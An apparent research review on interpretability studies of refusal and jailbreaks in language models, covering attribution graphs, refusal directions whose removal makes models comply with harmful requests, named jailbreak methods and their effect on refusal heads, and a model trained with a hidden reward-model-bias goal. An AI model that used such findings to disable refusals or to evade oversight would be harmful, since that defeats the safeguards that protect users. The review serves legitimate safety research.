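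The large figures in the third column need some caution because, for each pair, the researchers tried seven combinations of groups and a range of strengths, and kept the best result. For the question about books, this raised the success rate from 7% to 78%. That result shows that some combination of the labelled features can redirect the answer, but not that the complete set works as labelled.

### How stable the features are

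Birardi and Paulo also measured how much the graphs within each set of questions overlap, using the Jaccard index (the number of features two graphs share divided by the number that occur in either). The average was 0.47 for US states, 0.36 for products, 0.31 for books and 0.29 for paintings. Two graphs of 300 features each would share about 190 features at an index of 0.47, and about 130 at 0.29.

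They present these figures as stability across different wordings of a prompt, but the comparisons are between different entities. For the states, there are 1,225 pairs, which is exactly the number of ways to pick two from 50. The figures therefore measure how much the graph for Dallas has in common with the graph for, say, Oakland. Anyone who wants to generalise from a single prompt has more need to know whether the graph for Dallas would stay much the same if the question were reworded, and the figures don't measure that.

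The overlap falls from 0.54 in the early layers to 0.29 in the late ones for the states, and from 0.50 to 0.16 for products. Early features tend to represent words and grammar that all the questions share, while late ones promote particular answers. Dallas and Oakland, the pair that originally suggested the features were stable, have more overlap than about 93% of the pairs of states, so they made the features look more stable than they usually are.

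A feature shared by two graphs does not always have the same label in both. For states, 77% of shared features belonged to the same supernode in both graphs, and another 16% changed in a sensible way, for example from "say Austin" to "say Sacramento". The labels of the other 7% did not correspond. For books, 40% did not correspond, which the researchers attributed partly to difficulty matching literary names.

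All of this work concerns factual questions with one known answer and a fixed template, which are narrow tasks like those in earlier circuit analysis. The probes keep the grammar of the original prompt and change only its content. It is not obvious how to write such probes for a role-playing jailbreak several paragraphs long, and Birardi and Paulo have not tested the method on refusals or conversations.

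### Circuits for one prompt without features

Feature splitting does not arise if the nodes are the model's own attention heads and MLP layers, since these are the same on every prompt. Wu and Barez use these nodes in what they call query circuits. They score the edges as in task-level circuit analysis, but for a single prompt and its corrupted partner, without averaging across prompts.

A single prompt gives a poor estimate of its own circuit. On the task of choosing between names in GPT-2 small, Wu and Barez limited each circuit to 1,000 of the model's 32,491 edges. Circuits based on single prompts recovered less than 50% of the model's performance on average, while one circuit based on the whole dataset recovered about 65%. Wu and Barez attribute the poor recovery to noise in the gradients used to score the edges and to the scores ignoring how edges act in combination. Averaging over a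 dataset reduces the noise.

As a remedy, they score the edges separately for the original prompt and each paraphrase, build a circuit from each set of scores, and keep the circuit whose result on the original prompt is closest to the full model's. On multiple-choice exam questions, circuits chosen this way recovered about 60% of a small Llama model's performance with 1.3% of its edges, while circuits built from the original prompt's scores alone needed 52%. Averaging the scores over the paraphrases gave no improvement, perhaps because it also dilutes the scores of edges that matter only for the original question.

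Choosing the best of ten circuits by a score and then reporting that same score will inflate the result. Wu and Barez therefore tested whether higher-scoring circuits are more useful in practice, using prompts on which GPT-2 small showed a strong gender bias. Removing gender-related features found through the best circuit reduced the bias by 0.81 logits on average, compared with 0.23 for the worst circuit, so higher-scoring circuits do seem more useful.

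They also compared the circuits for one randomly chosen prompt about names, each with 500 edges. All the circuits, including the one for the whole task, shared 66 edges. Another 23 edges were in every circuit except the one found from the original prompt. Someone who studied only that prompt would have missed these edges, which were apparently part of the usual mechanism. Attribution graphs are calculated differently, so these numbers may not apply to them, but tracing a few paraphrases would be an easy precaution.

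Query circuits are no easier to apply to refusals than other task-level methods, because they still need a corrupted prompt and a score for the right answer. Wu and Barez see query circuits as complementary to graphs made with transcoders.

### Classifying graphs by their structure

Another way to avoid matching features is to ignore what they represent and compare the structure of whole graphs, such as how many nodes each graph has and how densely the nodes are connected. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) does this to detect mistakes in chains of thought, the intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer. It builds attribution graphs for correct and incorrect steps and trains a classifier to distinguish the two by the structure of their graphs.

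The structure was highly predictive of errors. The researchers also used their analysis to choose individual transcoder features to change, and these changes corrected some of the model's faulty reasoning. This is a stronger result than a correlation alone because it connects a pattern found across many graphs to features a person can alter in one of them.

This kind of classifier handles feature splitting well, because the graphs can keep the same structure whichever of, say, four narrow features fills a given role. But the errors left different structural signatures in different kinds of reasoning task, so a classifier trained on one kind may fail on another. The category "reasoning error" seems to cover several distinct failures, and the same could well be true of "jailbreak".

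The method also needs a large set of steps already labelled right or wrong. For refusals these labels would be easy to get, since anyone can see whether the model complied. It would be harder to make sure that the classifier had learned something about refusing, because harmful and harmless requests also differ in length and vocabulary, and those differences alone could change the number of nodes in a graph. Even a successful classifier would only flag suspicious graphs, and a researcher would still have to read them to find out what went wrong.

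### Counting one feature over many prompts

The least demanding way to look beyond one prompt is to pick an interesting feature from a single graph, run the model on many other texts, and count how often the feature is active. This takes one forward pass per text, and the researcher does not need to trace, prune or label any more graphs.

In the version of Haiku that has a hidden goal, Anthropic's researchers found that one of the features for reward-model biases was active in 100 of 100 dialogues and 1 of 100 controls. If the dialogues are a fair sample, the true rate is very likely above 97% in dialogues and below about 5% in texts like the controls. Only 200 texts were needed to support a claim about dialogues in general, which no single graph could have supported.

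The count shows only that the feature is present, which doesn't mean it affects the reply. When this model recommended chocolate for soup, for instance, the bias features had only a weak path to the answer. To find out how often the feature affects the reply, a researcher would have to suppress it in a sample of the dialogues and see which replies change.

A low count is harder to interpret than a high one. If a feature from the graph of one refusal is active in only 30% of other refusals, the other 70% may depend on a different mechanism, or on the same mechanism with a neighbouring feature replacing the original. Haiku's twelve "during" prompts would have caused this confusion, because no feature in their graphs was active on all twelve, even though Haiku completed them all with the same word.

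## What studies over many prompts show that one graph cannot

Counting how often one feature is active reveals slightly more than a single graph can. Much of the research on refusals and jailbreaks goes further, using hundreds or thousands of prompts and no attribution graphs. The best-known result is from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), which appeared nine months before Anthropic's graphs. They examined 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters and found in each one a single direction in the residual stream that largely controls whether the model refuses.

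### From one refusal direction to several

Arditi and colleagues found the direction by averaging. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the residual stream at the tokens between the end of the request and the start of the reply. The direction r is the difference between two averages:

r = (mean activation on harmful instructions) − (mean activation on harmless instructions)

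Each combination of layer and token position gives a candidate direction. The researchers chose the best candidate using 32 more harmful and 32 more harmless instructions, then tested it on separate sets of 100 each. Removing the direction made the models comply with many requests they would normally refuse. When it was added, they refused harmless requests, and one model replied that yoga could be dangerous when asked for three of its physical benefits.

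Because the researchers fixed the direction before using the test instructions, the results are successful predictions about new prompts, which the graph of the bleach advertisement does not support. The larger sample also showed where the effect was weaker. On another benchmark, of 159 harmful requests, Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) gave harmful answers to 79.9% after the direction was removed, but to only 22.6% when the developer's standard safety instructions came before the request. For a Qwen model of the same size, the standard instructions made little difference.

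These experiments show that one direction is enough to control refusal, but not whether other directions can control it too. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for more by training directions instead of averaging activations. They rewarded a direction if adding it caused refusals and removing it prevented them without changing replies to harmless requests. In Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models, they found cones of such directions with up to five dimensions. A cone contains every direction made by adding positive amounts of a few basis vectors. If there were only two basis vectors, one pointing north and the other east, the cone would contain every direction between them.

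The basis vectors are perpendicular but not necessarily independent. When the researchers removed one direction, the model expressed a perpendicular one less strongly in later layers, so they looked for directions that don't affect each other at any layer, and found several. Each new direction had less effect than the last, but removing several together had more effect than removing one, which suggests that the directions belong to different mechanisms.

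It is less clear how much the models use these directions on ordinary prompts. Wollschläger and colleagues showed that text can suppress one of them, but only with nonsense suffixes they had trained to do so, and 36% of those attacks succeeded. They also trained all the directions towards the same target replies, which they say may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

Models also refuse for reasons other than safety. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) calculated a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The kinds included hate speech, help with crime, requests the model cannot fulfil, and questions with missing information. Pairs of directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, though a few were almost perpendicular. The directions for safety refusals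 resembled one another more than they resembled those for missing information or missing abilities.

Adding any of the 11 directions made the models refuse more, but the wording of the refusals depended on the direction. Directions from incomplete questions produced short expressions of confusion, while those from a general safety dataset produced warnings about harm or illegality. Joad and colleagues conclude that the directions differ mainly in how a model refuses, and much less in whether it does.

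*Minionese* (2026), a multilingual safety benchmark, reports that Zhao and colleagues (2025) found one direction for harmfulness at the request and another for refusal at the tokens after it. Under some jailbreaks, the model still represents the request as harmful but no longer refuses. Lindsey and colleagues had likewise separated harmful-request features from refusal features in Haiku.

### Features shared by many refusals

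A direction is a coarse summary, since many features can contribute to it. In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) looked for the individual features that contribute to refusal in Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion). For each of seven categories of harmful request, they found the 20 features that mattered most to refusals. Seven features in Gemma and ten in Llama were in the top 20 for all seven categories.

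Changing only these shared features bypassed refusals far more often than changing only the features specific to one category, even within that category. In Llama, the category-specific features had little effect by themselves. Yeo and colleagues suggest that the category-specific features represent particular harms, such as violence or drugs, and influence refusal indirectly, while the shared features affect it more directly.

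They then suppressed features for harm and measured the effect on the refusal features, averaging over the seven categories.

| | Fall in refusal features | Fall after suppressing random features | Fall in probability of "I" | Fall after suppressing random features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.71 | 0.06 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.04 |

The bleach graph suggested the same order, from particular harms through harmful requests to refusal. The table extends that finding to seven kinds of harm and two more models, and the random features provide a comparison that the bleach experiments lacked. The table shows that harm features tend to drive refusal features, but it has no equivalent of the features for mixing bleach and ammonia, so it does not show how a model works out that a particular request is harmful.

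In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, an overlapping group (Prakash, Yeo and colleagues, 2025) studied the same two models with 861 harmful prompts. For each prompt, they looked for a small set of features whose removal would make the model comply. They narrowed down the candidates by checking which ones affected the probability of "I", the token from which Lindsey and colleagues traced their refusal graphs. Removing the sets they found made Gemma comply on 33% of the prompts and Llama on 70%. The method's success rate in Gemma is not much better than the rate Lindsey and colleagues estimated for their graphs.

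Of the 2,538 features that Prakash and colleagues identified in Gemma, 1,656 were inactive on the prompts where they supposedly mattered, as were 77 of the 110 in Llama. Yet leaving these features out of the sets cut the number of successes from about 284 prompts to 103 in Gemma, and from about 603 to 372 in Llama. They are probably backups, because when the researchers removed features in earlier layers, the inactive ones became active and restored the refusal. The backup heads in GPT-2's circuit for names behave similarly.

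An attribution graph of any of these prompts would leave out the backups because they are inactive. A reader might then wrongly expect the model to stop refusing when a researcher suppresses the features in the graph. Interventions on a single prompt could in principle reveal a backup, but showing that most of the features on a list are backups would take many prompts.

The study is much less informative about what the features mean. Most of their labels related to programming or punctuation, which Prakash and colleagues attribute either to the texts used for labelling or to the features encoding general grammar. They fairly point out that Lindsey and colleagues examined only one jailbreak prompt and did not reach a definitive explanation, but the account of the "BOMB" reply at least has steps that a person can follow and dispute.

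### Whether different attacks work in the same way

The account of the "BOMB" reply cannot show whether other jailbreaks work the same way. *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (Kirch, Weisser and colleagues, 2025) compares attacks directly, using 10,800 jailbreak attempts built by applying 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests. Since 35 times 300 is 10,500, the total presumably includes the 300 unmodified requests. The researchers ran the attempts on five open models and used an automatic grader to decide which had succeeded.

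Most jailbreak methods rarely worked. The median success rate was between 2% and 10% in four of the models and 26% in the fifth, a Mistral model with little safety training. The best method was not the same for every model, and its success rate ranged from 14% to more than 90%. A trace of one successful jailbreak therefore describes an unusual event, and finding out how unusual requires counting the failures too.

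Kirch and colleagues then trained probes to predict from the last token of a prompt whether the attack would succeed. Half of the training examples were successes, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. On new prompts made with methods from the training data, the probes were more than 80% accurate for three models and at least 70% for the other two. The researchers next left each of the ten most successful methods out of the training data in turn. On the omitted method, average accuracy was typically below 70%, and many probes did worse than guessing. Only the Mistral model had consistently better results.

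They conclude that different attacks exploit different features of the prompt. But success rates vary so much between methods that a probe could do well by identifying the method and predicting its usual success rate. Such a probe would fail on an unfamiliar method even if every attack affected the model in the same way.

Kirch and colleagues used the probes to guide changes to the models' activations. These changes could make a model more or less likely to comply with plain requests that involved no attack method. This is some evidence that the probes had picked up something that affects compliance, although it doesn't establish that each attack has its own mechanism.

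*JailbreakScope*, a USENIX Security 2026 paper by He, Wang and colleagues, reaches a more unified conclusion. The researchers tested seven jailbreak strategies on five models from the Llama and Vicuna families. In each model, they trained a probe to distinguish harmful from harmless requests, then found the attention heads that contribute most to opening words such as "Sorry" and "Sure". In Llama 2 (7 billion parameters), one head in layer 21 mainly promotes refusal, and one in layer 26 mainly promotes an affirmative reply.

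The more an attack shifted these heads from refusal towards affirmation, the more likely the probe was to classify the prompt as harmless. The correlation ranged from 0.64 to 0.79 across the five models. The method itself produces part of this correlation, because the researchers used the probe's direction to choose the opening words, and used those words to choose the heads.

He et al. report that every attack suppresses the refusal signal and strengthens the affirmative one, but their figures for Llama 2 are less uniform. The table below scales each head's activity so that 1 is the affirmative head's average on harmless requests and the refusal head's average on plain harmful requests.

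| Prompt | Affirmative head | Refusal head |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmless request | 1.00 | −0.08 |
| Plain harmful request | −0.02 | 1.00 |
| Suffix found by gradient search (GCG) | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Rewording by another model (PAIR) | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Nested fictional scenes (DeepInception) | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Rule-based rewriting (ReNeLLM) | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| Request disguised as code (CodeChameleon) | 1.00 | 0.48 |
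| Prompt evolved by trial and selection (AutoDAN) | 0.02 | 0.76 |
| Prompt evolved by random variation (GPTFuzz) | 0.07 | 0.28 |

The first two attacks leave the refusal head as active as it is on a plain harmful request, while the last two barely affect the affirmative head. The same attack can also have different effects in closely related models. Under rule-based rewriting, the refusal head's activity drops to 0.38 in Llama 2 but stays at 1.00 in the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna, a fine-tuned version of Llama. A researcher who traced one such prompt in one of these models could easily draw the wrong conclusion about the other.

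He and colleagues also followed both measures through the whole reply. Some replies open with a refusal and then answer the request anyway, the reverse of Haiku's "BOMB" reply. A safety team could not tell from a single reply of either kind which order to expect.

The two studies disagree partly because they cover different layers of the model. A successful attack has to change the first words of the reply or those that follow, so attacks will tend to look alike in the late layers that choose those words, though they can differ in how they produce that change. Kirch and colleagues trained on every layer, and the differences between attacks could lie in the early ones.

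### How often a mechanism operates

Lindsey and colleagues call their case studies "existence proofs", meaning concrete evidence that a mechanism operates in certain contexts. They suspect that similar mechanisms operate elsewhere, but say they cannot guarantee it. They ran most of their validation experiments only after finding a case that interested them.

A single example can settle some questions. One well-tested graph of a planned rhyme, for instance, refutes the claim that language models never plan ahead. But to judge whether a safety mechanism is reliable, a developer needs to know how often it operates, and one example provides very little evidence about that, even under ideal conditions.

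Suppose a mechanism operates on a share p of all prompts, and a researcher picks n of them at random. The chance that the mechanism operates on all n is pⁿ. If it does, the usual 95% lower bound on p is the value at which this would happen only 5% of the time:

p = 0.05^(1/n)

With one success from one prompt, a researcher can say with 95% confidence only that the mechanism operates on at least 5% of prompts. This lower bound rises to 74% with ten successes out of ten, 95% with 59 out of 59, and 98.5% with 200 out of 200.

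These bounds hold only for prompts picked at random, and Lindsey and colleagues describe their cases as a biased sample. If a mechanism operates on just 2% of prompts, a team that makes 200 graphs has a 98% chance of finding it at least once (1 − 0.98²⁰⁰). If the team then publishes only the clearest example, readers see one success from one prompt, just as they would if the true rate were 90%. So even the 5% bound is too high. Publishing 200 successes would not help if the team had chosen those prompts because the mechanism was visible in them.

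Studies with many prompts can also be limited by how they select them. Prakash and colleagues left out prompts that their models did not refuse, and Yeo and colleagues used only the seven of 11 categories in which the models refused more than 80% of requests. Their results therefore describe requests that a model reliably refuses, and may not hold for borderline ones. A random sample from a benchmark represents only that benchmark, and real users may write longer and less explicit requests. This limit also applies to the 200 refusals from SORRY-Bench.

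Studies over many prompts can also mislead if they only count how often a feature is active. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* describes a feature for apologetic wording that is active on 97% of refusals by a small Qwen model, but when the researchers strengthened it, no reply began with "Sorry" or "Oops". A different feature controls how this model's refusals begin, so a count would have picked out the wrong one. An attribution graph of one refusal might have avoided this mistake, because it ranks features by their estimated effect on the output.

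The rate can also differ between models. The same paper reports that the small Qwen model reverses the default found in Gemma 2. Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) behaves more like Gemma and Claude. When asked about events after its training data ended, it declines in 97.5% of the cases where it does not answer correctly. Even 200 random graphs of Haiku could not show which of these patterns is typical of language models.

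### False alarms on harmless prompts

A refusal mechanism can fail by missing harmful requests or by rejecting harmless ones. The bleach graph does not show whether the same features would make Haiku refuse a parent who asks which cleaning products to keep apart. Testing this requires harmless prompts, preferably ones that resemble the harmful request.

Joad and colleagues built this comparison into their test set of 200 prompts. It has 50 harmful requests that the unmodified model refuses, 50 harmful ones that it answers, 50 harmless ones that it answers and 50 harmless ones that it wrongly refuses.

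They then added each of the 11 refusal directions in turn. In Gemma 2 (9 billion parameters), the refusal rate rose to between 92% and 100% for harmful requests, depending on the direction, but also to between 93% and 100% for harmless ones. If they had tested only harmful requests, every direction would have looked like an excellent safety measure. The model was refusing nearly everything at these strengths, so it is not surprising that the 11 results were similar. However, the researchers report the same trade-off at lower strengths and in the other two models.

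When most requests are harmless, even a low rate of false alarms can mean that most alarms are false. Suppose a company uses a harmful-request feature as an alarm, and the feature is active on 95% of harmful requests and 2% of harmless ones. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, 100,000 requests will include 100 harmful ones, and the alarm will catch 95 of them. It will also go off for 1,998 of the 99,900 harmless requests, so fewer than 5% of the alarms will be genuine. The company could not calculate this from any number of refusal graphs, because it depends on how often the feature is active on harmless requests.

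### What an average can hide

Larger samples are well justified for measuring how often something happens, but less so for explaining how a model produced a particular reply, because most of these studies report averages, and an average may not describe any actual prompt.

Suppose a model refuses half of a set of prompts through mechanism X and the other half through mechanism Y. On each prompt, the mechanism in use has an effect of 2 and the other has none, so each has an average effect of 1 across the set. A researcher who took these averages as a description of the model would wrongly conclude that it combines two moderate influences on each prompt. Attribution graphs of two prompts, one from each half, could show the difference.

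Averages are more misleading when a feature has opposite effects on different prompts. For example, a feature for medical language might raise the chance of refusal by one unit when someone asks about doses of a dangerous drug, and lower it by one unit when someone asks about anatomy. If the dataset has equal numbers of each, the average effect is zero, and the researcher would discard a feature that affects the outcome on every prompt. Averaging the absolute effects would give 1 and keep the feature, but it would also give positive scores to features whose effects are random noise. Plotting the effect on each prompt is safer than either average.

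The refusal direction is an average, and measurements by Joad and colleagues help explain why it works so well. If 11 directions of equal length each have a cosine similarity of 0.5 with all the others, their average has a similarity of about 0.74 with each of them. The average is therefore more similar to each kind of refusal than the kinds are to each other, although no kind of refusal uses exactly that direction.

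Something similar appears in their results for Gemma. When they removed a direction calculated from a single kind of refusal, the model answered at most 14.1% of the harmful requests it had refused, compared with 81.1% when they removed one calculated from a mixture of all 11 kinds. The mixed direction is the most useful for controlling the model, although it is the least informative about any one refusal. The low figures for single kinds of refusal are hard to reconcile with a statement elsewhere in the paper that removing the main safety direction makes safety refusals collapse.

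Researchers can still use large samples and divide the prompts into groups, as Joad and colleagues did with kinds of refusal and Kirch and colleagues did with attacks. But they have to guess the right groups beforehand, and if the groups don't separate two mechanisms, the averages will still mix them. Single-prompt graphs could help by showing which distinctions matter before anyone designs the larger study.

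### How stable a task-level circuit is

The evidence is mixed on whether a circuit found from a whole dataset is more stable than an explanation of one prompt. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) re-examined GPT-2's circuit for names, which had originally recovered 87% of the model's performance, and changed only the test.

The score rose when Miller and colleagues disabled individual connections outside the circuit instead of whole heads, and in one version the median was well over 100%. It fell when they replaced activations with values from another prompt instead of an average over prompts. It was higher for sentences in which the repeated name comes first. They also compared the methods of seven earlier circuit studies and found that no two were the same.

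Even the order of the arithmetic affected the score. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all prompts and then calculated the percentage recovered. Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives a substantially higher score. For example, if the full model has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two prompts and the circuit has 3 and 2, both average 2.5. The first method therefore gives 100%, although the circuit doesn't match the model on either prompt. The second method averages 75% and 200%, which gives 137.5%.

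The real data had a similar problem. The percentage recovered varied widely from prompt to prompt, and in a few cases it reached tens of thousands of per cent. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts. We therefore cannot assume that the published circuit is responsible for any particular answer.

They argue that the method of disabling components partly defines the task. They demonstrate this on a tiny transformer that other researchers had built from a known program, so its correct algorithm was known. One connection carries only the positions of the tokens. Setting it to zero destroys that information, so the connection appears necessary. Replacing its value with one from another prompt changes nothing, because the positions are the same in both prompts. The connection is therefore part of the circuit under the first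 method but not the second, and both answers are reasonable.

The choice of prompts also matters, because the effect of a connection varies between prompts for the same task. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) measured this variation in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*. In GPT-2 small, with exact patching, the standard deviation was often close to half the average effect. With the faster gradient methods that most researchers now use, it was often larger than the average.

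They then repeated the whole circuit search for three standard tasks and three models, using 100 resampled versions of each dataset, drawn at random from the original prompts with repeats allowed. Two circuits for the same task and model had an average Jaccard index of 0.56. If each circuit had 100 connections, they would share about 72. Paraphrasing the prompts changed the circuits less, giving an index of 0.80, or about 89 shared connections in the same example.

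Changing the method had larger effects. In a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, some reasonable combinations of settings produced circuits that had almost nothing in common with a typical circuit, with an index below 0.1. These numbers need some caution because the circuits were tiny. For the task of choosing between names, they had 3 to 12 connections and disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts, so the comparison was between poor circuits. But for the greater-than task, two circuits that each disagreed with the model on only 20% of prompts also overlapped very little with the typical one.

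Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average index over resampled datasets is above 0.8. For standard tasks, they found only 0.56. *Certified Circuits* (2026) tries to solve this problem by guaranteeing that a circuit will stay the same under limited changes to the dataset, and its literature review found no earlier method that did so.

Méloux and colleagues studied three narrow tasks with fixed templates and clear answers, and they note that instability could take a different form in open-ended text. Studying refusals involves even more choices, since a researcher has to decide which harms to include, how people might phrase the requests, and what counts as a matching harmless prompt.

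The same study also partly supports single-prompt explanations. Researchers can calculate exactly how a component affects one prompt, given one fixed replacement value. Sampling becomes a concern when they generalise from that result. An attribution graph doesn't need a sample to describe its own prompt, although it still depends on the choice of transcoder and pruning cut-offs. But if effects in Haiku vary as much as they do in GPT-2, a connection in one refusal graph could easily be half or one and a half times as strong as in the average refusal.
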